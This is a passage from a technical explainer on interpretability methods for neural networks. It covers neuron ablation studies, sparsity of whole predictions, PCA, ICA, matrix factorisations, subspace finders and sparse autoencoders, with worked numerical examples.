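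Neurons can appear together without acting together, so each community had to pass three tests on new prompts. The tests use *KL divergence*, which measures how much the model's predictions change. A KL divergence of d means that the tokens the intact model favours have become, in a weighted average, about e^d times less likely.

1. Setting the community's neurons to zero must give a KL divergence of at least 0.7, which means about half as likely.
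2. Setting all the MLP neurons in the same layers to zero must also give at least 0.7. Otherwise those layers had no real effect to explain.
3. Setting all of them to zero *except* the community must give at most 0.2, which means about 1.2 times less likely.

In the second and third tests, they also spared a few "always on" neurons. The layers they studied contain 17 of these, each of which was among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts.

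### Six neurons for "an"

One community of neurons specialises in predicting the word after "an", which has to start with a vowel sound. The community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

That shows the community is specific, but not that it works every time the article appears. To check whether it does, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. They focused on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. In the intact model, the top prediction had an average probability of 0.57.

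| What they did in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top prediction's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Set the six neurons to zero | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Set everything to zero except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Kept only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

A KL divergence of 4.99 means that the tokens the model favoured became about 150 times less likely. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Setting six random neurons to zero usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the original six and the four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, made the favoured tokens only about 5% less likely.

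Losing six neurons did more harm than losing nearly all the neurons in these layers, probably because many of the others make words that suit the meaning more likely, whatever letter they start with. Without the six, nothing in these layers makes "crucial" less likely.

Ablating the six neurons made little difference on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where "example" is a fixed part of the phrase. The six are also "sufficient" only in the narrow sense that they can stand in for the MLPs of six layers at one position, while attention and the other 26 MLPs run as usual.

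### Redundancy among the six

To see how the six neurons contribute to the behaviour, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of keeping and removing them on 100 prompts. They held all other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
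| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest and produces most of the effect on its own, but removing it from the full set makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this *redundant voting*, meaning that the neurons contribute unequal amounts to the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

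This redundancy is a serious problem for anyone who ablates neurons one at a time. Here, each of the six neurons would appear useless, although together they nearly determine the model's choice of word. Redundancy also allows two circuits with few neurons in common to be equally faithful, which may be one reason attribution methods disagree.

One exception is a community that copies names from earlier in the text, where removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

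If the six neurons are redundant because they all push the residual stream in roughly the same direction, that direction might describe their joint effect better than a list of the neurons. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities of neurons to work this way and others to carry out successive steps of a computation, but they haven't yet determined which are which.

### How much ordinary text do such groups explain?

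For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% for four or more layers and to 3.3% for twelve or more. When communities are limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts still have at least one layer explained.

Some communities would pass by luck, because there were thousands of them and many sets of layers to try. Shilov and colleagues estimated how many by shuffling neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. On a smaller set of prompts, the real communities covered 9.9% and the shuffled ones 2.9%, so chance doesn't explain about 7 percentage points of the coverage.

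The behaviours behind this figure are mostly simple. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify the communities from one level of detail, and 42% of them complete common phrases such as "each other". About another 20% suppress a particular word, such as "fraction", that the model would otherwise predict too often. Retrieval and computation, which include recalling facts and arithmetic, account for under 3% of the prompts that these communities explain, or less than 0.2% of all prompts. Some of the labels may be wrong, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

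The method can also miss small sets of neurons, so the model may still rely on one for a prompt that has no community. It examines only the last position in each prompt, so it can't find neurons that read a number at one position and pass it on to another. At each level of detail, it also puts every neuron in just one community, even if the neuron has several uses. As a check on the scoring, Shilov and colleagues confirmed that their top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had found by another method.

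### How many neurons does a whole prediction need?

While the previous experiments isolate one behaviour or a few layers, Tigges and colleagues reduced the activity of a whole model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on general text. The model has a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total at each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

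An average can hide large failures. If the original loss were 2, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058. That could mean slightly worse predictions on every token, or no change on 99% of tokens and a rise of 5.8 on each of the others. This is one reason to test neurons on unusual prompts, as testingthewaters suggests.

The result also came from a single model, and Tigges and colleagues didn't cut its *shared expert*, which every token passes through. inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of layer by layer, lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

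inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary *dense* models in which every token uses every neuron. For each model, the question was how many neurons it must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
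| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Larger models are therefore sparser only if we measure sparsity by share. The number matters more to somebody who wants to read everything behind a prediction, and the 286,000 neurons needed in the largest model are too many to read.

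But that figure is probably too high. Both studies rank neurons by the size of their activations, which is a poor guide to what matters for the next token. When Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by activation size alone, the resulting communities covered 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities did. Multiplying the activations by the gradient raised this to 9.9%. A ranking that used gradients might therefore reach the same loss with far fewer neurons. The 2.9% limit is also stricter for better models. It allows the loss to rise by 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only by 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.

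Even so, better rankings are unlikely to bring 286,000 down to near 200. The agreement circuit only has to account for one difference between two sentences, and every other neuron still contributes its average value. In the experiments on whole predictions, the discarded neurons contribute nothing, and the remaining ones have to handle the grammar, topic, style and facts behind every possible next word. A model can have small circuits for many behaviours and still need a very large number of neurons to produce a sentence.

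Mixture-of-experts models raise another problem. inneratom-ai found that their neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. If an expert receives mostly cooking text, its neurons will mostly activate on cooking words, whatever their weights are. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the selectivity there comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the problem may be smaller there.

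### Describing what the neurons do

Sorting of this kind could make neurons seem easier to describe than they are. Tigges and colleagues guard against a related problem by grouping a neuron's activations into *causal modes*, based on what causes them and how the model uses them rather than on the text. A neuron that responds to two kinds of text still has one mode if the model uses it the same way in both. Modes can also reveal a second function that is easy to overlook, such as a rare mode for tornadoes in a neuron for Colorado.

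Tigges and colleagues found few modes in most neurons, but this doesn't by itself show that neurons are better units than other directions, since the grouping method might find few modes in any direction. They therefore include random directions as baselines. The count favours the neuron basis only if neurons have clearly fewer or simpler modes than those directions.

The best evidence for their descriptions is still the simulation test, in which the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage from ablation. This is a kind of test of whether the description itself is sufficient. If at most 0.10 of the lost performance were recoverable, the description would restore about 0.073. However, the result applies to strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

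Shone and Dunlap describe neurons by what they write, as with the "John" neuron. That neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes in the opposite direction to its output vector.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to turn output vectors into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed the lens to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words, and described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues think that such concepts are a small part of what goes on in a model, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once, but if a neuron writes "John" together with something that the model never puts into words, the lens could easily miss the second part.

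Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether an output vector means the same thing throughout the model. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This makes descriptions much more useful, because researchers can compare neurons from different layers without a separate translation for each layer. It also helps explain how neurons in layers 2 to 14 could all push the model towards words that start with a vowel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) builds on this by using output vectors to steer models.

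Their results on facts show that the neurons involved in a behaviour can be describable without being few. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so there is rarely a single neuron to find and edit. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so someone tracing it can interpret most of them.

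## Finding better axes without labels

The experiments on verb agreement, "an" and whole predictions all used the model's neurons as their units. Other units might be simpler, and researchers can search for them in the activations or the weights without labelling any inputs first. A layer's axes can be rotated in infinitely many ways, so every method needs a rule for preferring one set of axes to another. A method fails when its rule doesn't suit the network.

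### Principal components

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) prefers the directions along which activations vary most:

1. Subtract the average activation vector from every activation vector.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together.
3. Find the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to it, and so on.

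PCA is a good way to summarise a layer in a few numbers, and participants in the AlexNet user study found the components easier to follow than neurons. But a layer can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't correspond to one feature. PCA finds the features only if they are uncorrelated, lie at right angles to one another and differ in variance.

Suppose a layer contains two independent sources, s₁ and s₂. Each is 0 with probability 0.9, √10 (about 3.16) with probability 0.05 and −√10 with probability 0.05. The variance of each source is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Because the variance is 1, its kurtosis is simply the average fourth power, 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

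y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2  
y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Each new reading has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the covariance between them is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The covariance matrix is unchanged, as it would be at any other angle, so PCA cannot distinguish the sources from a mixture of them. In a real sample the variances will differ slightly by chance, and those differences will determine the angle PCA returns.

Kurtosis does change with the angle. The average fourth power of y₁ is (10 + 6 + 10)/4 = 6.5, where the 6 comes from inputs on which both sources are active.

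| Axes turned by | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 10 |
| 22.5° | 1 | 8.25 |
| 45° | 1 | 6.5 |

Each source is zero 90% of the time and large otherwise. A 45-degree mixture of two sources is nonzero 18.5% of the time, but usually smaller, with a size of 2.24. Mixing independent sources makes the distribution of readings closer to a bell curve, so we can find the sources by searching for directions whose readings are least like one.

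### Independent components and varimax

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) does this in two steps:

1. Run PCA and divide each component by its standard deviation, which is called *whitening*. Independent sources end up at right angles after this step, even if they overlapped before.
2. Rotate the axes to make the readings as unlike a bell curve as possible, for example by maximising kurtosis.

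*Varimax*, an older method from factor analysis, maximises the variance of the squared entries in a table of numbers. For whitened readings, that variance is the average fourth power minus 1. In the example, the variance is 9 for each source and 5.5 for each 45-degree mixture, so varimax also recovers the sources. People more often apply varimax to the directions themselves, where it favours directions that involve few neurons.

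Neither method works if the sources are Gaussian, with values that follow a bell curve. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance have a kurtosis of 3 at every angle, and their mixtures are just as independent as the sources. Their joint distribution is the same after any rotation, so no other statistic of the activations could help. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because once ICA has found all the others, only one direction remains.

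ICA can't return more sources than the layer has dimensions, and it assumes that the sources are independent, although features such as "Paris" and "France" often occur together. In practice, a few extreme values can also dominate kurtosis. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) left PCA and ICA out of its comparison because earlier studies had found both weaker than SAEs in causal tests.

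### Parts that add up

We can also write the search for axes as a factorisation. Put the activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a direction, and Y records how much of each direction each input uses. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) presents several familiar methods as versions of this problem with different constraints.

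| Method | Constraint on the directions | Constraint on the amounts |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | At right angles, with length one | None |
| k-means clustering | None | Each input uses one direction, in the amount 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative entries | No negative amounts |
| Semi-NMF | None | No negative amounts |

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can choose a rotation because its parts can add but never cancel. Suppose three inputs give the activation vectors (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). All three are non-negative combinations of the two neuron axes. NMF rules out the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 because the second has a negative entry and (0, 3) would need a negative amount of it. In images, NMF tends to find parts such as eyes and noses.

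Gated neurons often have negative activations, which NMF can't represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that removing the negative values beforehand may distort the activations, and reports that most work on extracting features from activations uses semi-NMF instead. But semi-NMF allows directions with negative entries, so it constrains the axes less than NMF does. It could also rebuild the three vectors above from (2, −1) and (−1, 2). For example, (0, 3) is the first plus twice the second. Semi-NMF therefore needs another rule to choose between the two answers.

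### Groups of neurons in language models

Shafran and colleagues add such a rule by limiting each direction to a few neurons. They apply semi-NMF to MLP activations:

1. Record the activations for every token in a set of texts, and fill Z and Y with random numbers, with none below zero in Y.
2. Keep Y fixed and calculate the Z that gives the smallest squared error.
3. Keep only the largest 1% of entries in each direction, by absolute size, and set the others to zero.
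4. Keep Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by a non-negative factor chosen to reduce the error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error stops improving.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 1% is about 143 neurons. The sum of their output vectors, each weighted by the neuron's entry in Z, shows what the group writes to the residual stream. Y also shows which tokens gave rise to each group, so the researchers can use those tokens to describe the group.

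They tested the groups in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. For each group, a language model wrote a description, then new sentences, some that fit the description and some that didn't. More than three quarters of the groups matched the activations better on the sentences that fit. The groups did about as well as large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same small dataset.

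For steering, the groups beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. They often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, which needs labels because it subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about a concept. But the scores were low. The judge rated concept and fluency from 0 to 2, and the combined average for Llama peaked at about 0.45. Raising the limit from 1% of the neurons to 10% lowered the average in all five layers, so the stricter limit seems to help.

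The groups for the seven weekdays share a core of neurons. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying that core raised the raw score of every weekday's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day's group raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. A core neuron therefore takes part in seven related features, which is closer to Cammarata's account of polysemantic neurons than to superposition.

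The main weakness is small scale. The dataset for the main comparisons had only 200 sentences, written to illustrate 20 concepts, and the factorisations had at most 400 directions. SAEs are hard to train on so little data, so the same-size SAEs are a weak baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also finds few systematic comparisons at large scale.

### Using the next layer to choose the axes

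Everything so far looks only at the activations, but a direction can vary a great deal without affecting the output. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use the next layer to choose the rotation. They start at the last layer and work backwards:

1. Run PCA on the layer, drop directions with almost no variance and whiten the rest.
2. For many inputs, calculate the gradient of each of the next layer's features along this layer's directions.
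3. Run a second PCA on those gradients, without subtracting their average, and rotate the axes to match it.
4. Drop directions that have no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

In the two-source example, suppose one later feature rises by 2 for each unit of s₁ and another rises by 1 for each unit of s₂. The gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the second PCA picks out the sources. This works even for Gaussian sources, because it doesn't depend on their distribution. But if both slopes were 1, the second PCA would have the same tie as the first.

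The aim is to find directions that matter to the computation and have few connections between layers. Bushnaq and colleagues first compared the resulting basis with ordinary PCA on five small transformers that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, a task that networks usually solve with waves of several frequencies. Across all five models, PCA included about 14 directions in the middle layer that didn't matter to the output, while the new basis included 3. However, the new basis's directions were more likely than PCA's to isolate a single frequency in only one of the five models.

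The method did better on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In each layer it found one direction that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along that direction to its average for the image's true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the direction to tell the two groups apart.

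On GPT-2 Small, the benefits mostly disappeared. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the others were about as hard to interpret as principal components. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its moderate activations. In both bases, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of a layer's connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight advantage.

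Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than dimensions. This fits with Linsefors's view that superposition is more likely in the residual stream than among MLP neurons, since much of what they decomposed was the residual stream. But the gradients may also be a poor guide to features in language models, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

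### Splitting one neuron by its vocabulary

Kurtosis can also help us interpret weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method that splits a single neuron's weight vector into directions called *vocabulary channels* without using any text. Multiplying a weight vector by the matrix U, which holds the model's output vector for each token, gives one score per token. The kurtosis of these scores is high when the weight vector is strongly connected to a few tokens and almost unconnected to the rest.

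Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that this kurtosis is related to meaning. They compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that an earlier study had identified as representing single concepts. The typical concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% of those in OLMo 7B.

To find a channel v in a weight vector w, ROTATE minimises:

L = 1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + K(vU))

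K is excess kurtosis, so the two sources in the earlier example would have a value of 7 and their mixtures 3.5. The cosine term keeps v close to the original neuron, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The steps are:

1. Reflect w in a random plane (strictly, a hyperplane) to get a vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust the plane by gradient descent until L stops falling.
3. Mask the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search has to find different ones.
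4. Repeat for 50 channels.

Extreme values cause trouble here too. The search kept settling on "glitch tokens", which rarely appear in the model's training data and have unusually long vectors, so Avrahamy and colleagues mask the known ones from the start.

They tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A channel counts as *faithful* if sentences written from its description activate the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences do. For *completeness*, a judge sees an input that strongly activates the neuron and has to pick the matching channel's description out of five. The baseline replaces the channels with the 15 SAE latents most closely aligned with the neuron's weights.

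| | Llama 3.1, layer 18 | Llama 3.1, layer 22 | Gemma 2, layer 4 | Gemma 2, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Faithfulness, better SAE baseline | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness, better SAE baseline | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Completeness, guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

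ROTATE scores highest in every comparison, but the SAEs were trained to represent the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried an ICA algorithm, which scored at about chance. They ran it on token vectors similar to the neuron's weights, so we can't infer from this result how well ICA works on activations.

Removing a channel from the neuron's input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the inputs assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others. One neuron in Gemma 2 activates positively on text about negation and polarity, such as minus signs in code, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its channels account for both kinds of activation, which supports treating the two signs of a gated neuron separately.

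In a sample of 20 neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the neuron itself. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what randomly chosen tokens would have. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the channels reveal tokens missing from the neuron's own top list. The same result would also occur if the search led to tokens that have little to do with the neuron, so the case for the channels depends on the tests of behaviour.

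Avrahamy and colleagues fixed the number of channels at 50 in advance, so it doesn't measure how polysemantic a neuron is. The channels also don't form a new set of axes for the layer, because each neuron gets its own list and the channels overlap, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.22 at the best-scoring settings. ROTATE can miss anything a neuron does that isn't visible in the vocabulary, such as tracking position.

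Even so, the channels yield good descriptions of neurons. A judge preferred descriptions built from channels to those from Choi and colleagues' method 63 to 69% of the time on moderately strong activations (ranked 100 to 500), which descriptions based on a neuron's top examples tend to miss.

### Splitting the weights of a whole network

*Parameter decomposition* looks for components of the weights across a network instead of inside one neuron. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed a first version in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey followed it with *stochastic parameter decomposition*. The later method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

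W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one vector, u. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any one input.

The earlier features A and B, which lie along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, show how this rule chooses axes. Suppose the next matrix has one piece that reads A and another that reads B. On the input (2, 2), which contains only A, the second piece outputs zero, so we can remove it without changing anything. If we had split the matrix by neuron, we would need both pieces, because both neurons are active. The rule therefore favours A and B, provided that they often occur separately.

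The method applies the rule by training small networks to estimate how important each piece is on each input. It then shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. A piece counts as unimportant only if removing part or all of it would not change the output.

Both 2025 studies relied mainly on toy models with known mechanisms, which the methods could recover. A language model has no known mechanism to check the result against, and the result depends on how heavily the training penalises active components. So the VPD result that Linsefors cites, fewer active components than neurons, shows that a compact description exists but not that it is the only one.

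### Subspaces for features that exclude one another

All these methods return directions, which suit a feature such as "this text is French" better than one such as "the previous token", which has thousands of possible values. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that a network can safely superpose the values of such a variable because only one occurs at a time, but that it should keep features that occur together at right angles so they don't interfere. In a toy model with two groups of 20 features and 12 dimensions, training gave each group its own subspace, with superposition only inside it.

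To find such subspaces in a trained model, they divide the axes into groups and look for a rotation that makes this total as small as possible:

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ (distance from vector n to its nearest neighbour within group s)

Suppose a layer represents the previous token, which has three possible values, and the topic, which has four. If we project the activation vectors onto the subspace that encodes the token, each one falls on one of three points, so near neighbours are easy to find. In a subspace that mixes token and topic, there may be up to 12 points, so the nearest neighbour is usually further away.

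The method starts with small groups of equal size. During training, it estimates how much information each pair of groups shares and merges pairs that share too much. It stops when no such pair remains.

Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had located five pieces of information, such as the previous token or a starting year. They used interchange interventions to replace one subspace at a time. They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was, with 0 meaning that all the subspaces have the same effect and a value close to 1 meaning that one has nearly all of it. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

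| How they chose the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour method | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.56 |
| PCA, in two orders | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| The residual stream's own axes | 0.21 |
| Random axes | 0.21 |

The stream's own axes did no better than random ones, which fits the weak preference for them that de Varda and colleagues found. The lead over SAE clusters is less secure because Huang and Hahn report the settings that scored best on these same tests. The clusters also did better on two of the five tests before any adjustment for the size or variance of the subspaces.

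Huang and Hahn also tried the method on two larger models, using prompts that contradict facts stored in the model, such as a text in which Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one subspace of 256 dimensions affected only the use of stored knowledge ("Physics"), and another of 64 affected only copying from the text ("Literature"). Nobody has mapped the circuits behind this behaviour, so we can't check whether the division is right. The method is also much too coarse for something like the circle of weekdays, because it starts from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, and they couldn't interpret some of the small subspaces it found.

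### Many small subspaces

Goodfire's *block-sparse featuriser* looks for much smaller subspaces and allows them to overlap. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, explain the basic version:

1. Multiply the activation vector by a learned matrix and add a constant to each entry.
2. Divide the results into blocks, for example of 16 numbers each.
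3. Calculate the length of each block, keep the few longest blocks and set the others to zero.
4. Rebuild the activation vector from the remaining blocks, and train the whole system to reduce the error.

The method assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few low-dimensional shapes. We can identify the concepts present from the active blocks, and the variety of each concept from the values inside its block. In an image generator, changing the values inside one block changed the twists of a pretzel. With tens of thousands of blocks, the featuriser is close to the overcomplete dictionaries used in SAEs, except that each unit is a subspace.

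On artificial data made from known shapes, the featuriser recovered the shapes much better than an SAE did, even when the researchers gave the SAE its best set of directions for each shape. For real vision models, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares methods by *description length*, the amount of information needed to record the activations. All three versions of the featuriser gave shorter descriptions than methods based on single directions.

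InceptionV1's curve detectors are neurons that each respond to curves at certain angles. The featuriser put all the angles into one block, where the position changes smoothly as a curve rotates. The block also contained a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. The neurons were readable, but nobody would have noticed this shared structure by looking at them one at a time.

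In DINOv3, another vision model, most blocks used only two to four of their 16 available dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest this is because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. If so, the number may be quite different for text. They haven't reported results for language models.

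## Learning a dictionary with more directions than neurons

A rotation cannot give each feature its own axis when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. We then need a *dictionary*, a list of directions that can be longer than the number of dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns single directions and is more common than the block-sparse featuriser, which learns small subspaces.

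When a dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, the same activation vector can be written as a combination of those directions in more than one way. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (3, 4) equals 5 × d₃, but it also equals 3 × d₁ + 4 × d₂, as well as any weighted average of these two combinations.

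Sparsity lets us choose between them. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, d₃'s feature is active on one input in 100, while the other two are active together on one in 10,000. The answer with a single active entry is therefore about 100 times more likely, and the pair would also need exactly the right strengths, which makes it less likely still. Sparsity also helps us find the directions. Because features are rarely active together, the activation vectors gather along three lines, and no pair of axes can match all three.

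Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself can't extract, whereas the autoencoder does about the same kind of computation as an MLP layer.

They had also tried to avoid the problem by training models with very sparse activations, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. Suppose, for example, that four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and a single neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron detects one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens when any other feature occurs, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron detects two features, the model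 always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition.

### From activation vector to latents and back

An SAE processes an activation vector x in three steps:

1. The *encoder* takes one weighted sum of x for each dictionary entry and adds a constant: z = W_enc x + b_enc.
2. An activation rule sets most of these numbers to zero, which leaves the *latents* f.
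3. The *decoder* adds up the dictionary directions, each multiplied by its latent, plus a constant: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training adjusts all the weights to make x̂ close to x while few latents are active. The original loss is:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The second term, the *L1 penalty*, increases the loss as the latents become more active. The directions must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the directions.

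Suppose the encoder reads (3, 4) by projecting it onto the three directions above. The readings are 3, 4 and 5.

| Activation rule | Latents | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no constant | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, constant of −4 | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| TopK, keeping one latent | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 4.2 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

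Without a constant, ReLU counts the overlap between the directions twice. A negative constant sets the wrong latents to zero but also shrinks the right one. A trained encoder can partly correct this with larger weights, but the L1 penalty still makes latents too small. For example, with only d₃ active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2 rather than f = 5.

TopK avoids this by keeping only the k largest latents, at full strength, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU keeps every latent that exceeds its own learned threshold. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

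The encoder can use different directions from the decoder's. Projecting onto d₁ gives 3 for both (3, 0) and (3, 4), although only the first contains d₁'s feature. If the encoder takes the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead, the results are 3 and 0.

### Where to train, how wide and how sparse

Researchers can train an SAE on MLP activations, on the outputs of MLP or attention blocks, or on the residual stream. The residual stream includes everything written to it so far, but SAEs trained on it at neighbouring layers learn very similar latents, which wastes computation.

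A dictionary can list only as many features as it has entries, so its width matters. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues argue in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that autoencoders have to be very large because language models learn so many concepts. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of eight widths on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. *Loss recovered* is the share of the loss increase from zeroing the layer that the model avoids when it runs on the autoencoder's reconstructed vectors instead.

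| Latents | Average number active | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last eightfold increase in width lowers the error by only 22%. Very wide dictionaries also tend to contain many *dead* latents, which never activate. Bricken and colleagues reset these latents during training to point toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

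The number of active latents is a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that the trade-off was smooth, with no sharp bend to suggest a correct setting. The setting also affects what a latent detects. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. Those in SAEs with few active latents were usually right when they activated but missed many words, while those in SAEs with many active latents missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

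### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output shows what the output contains, but not how the MLP computed it. A *transcoder* instead predicts the MLP's output from its input. Each latent connects a pattern in the input to a vector in the output, so we can use the latents to trace a circuit through the block.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, also tested a version with a direct linear path:

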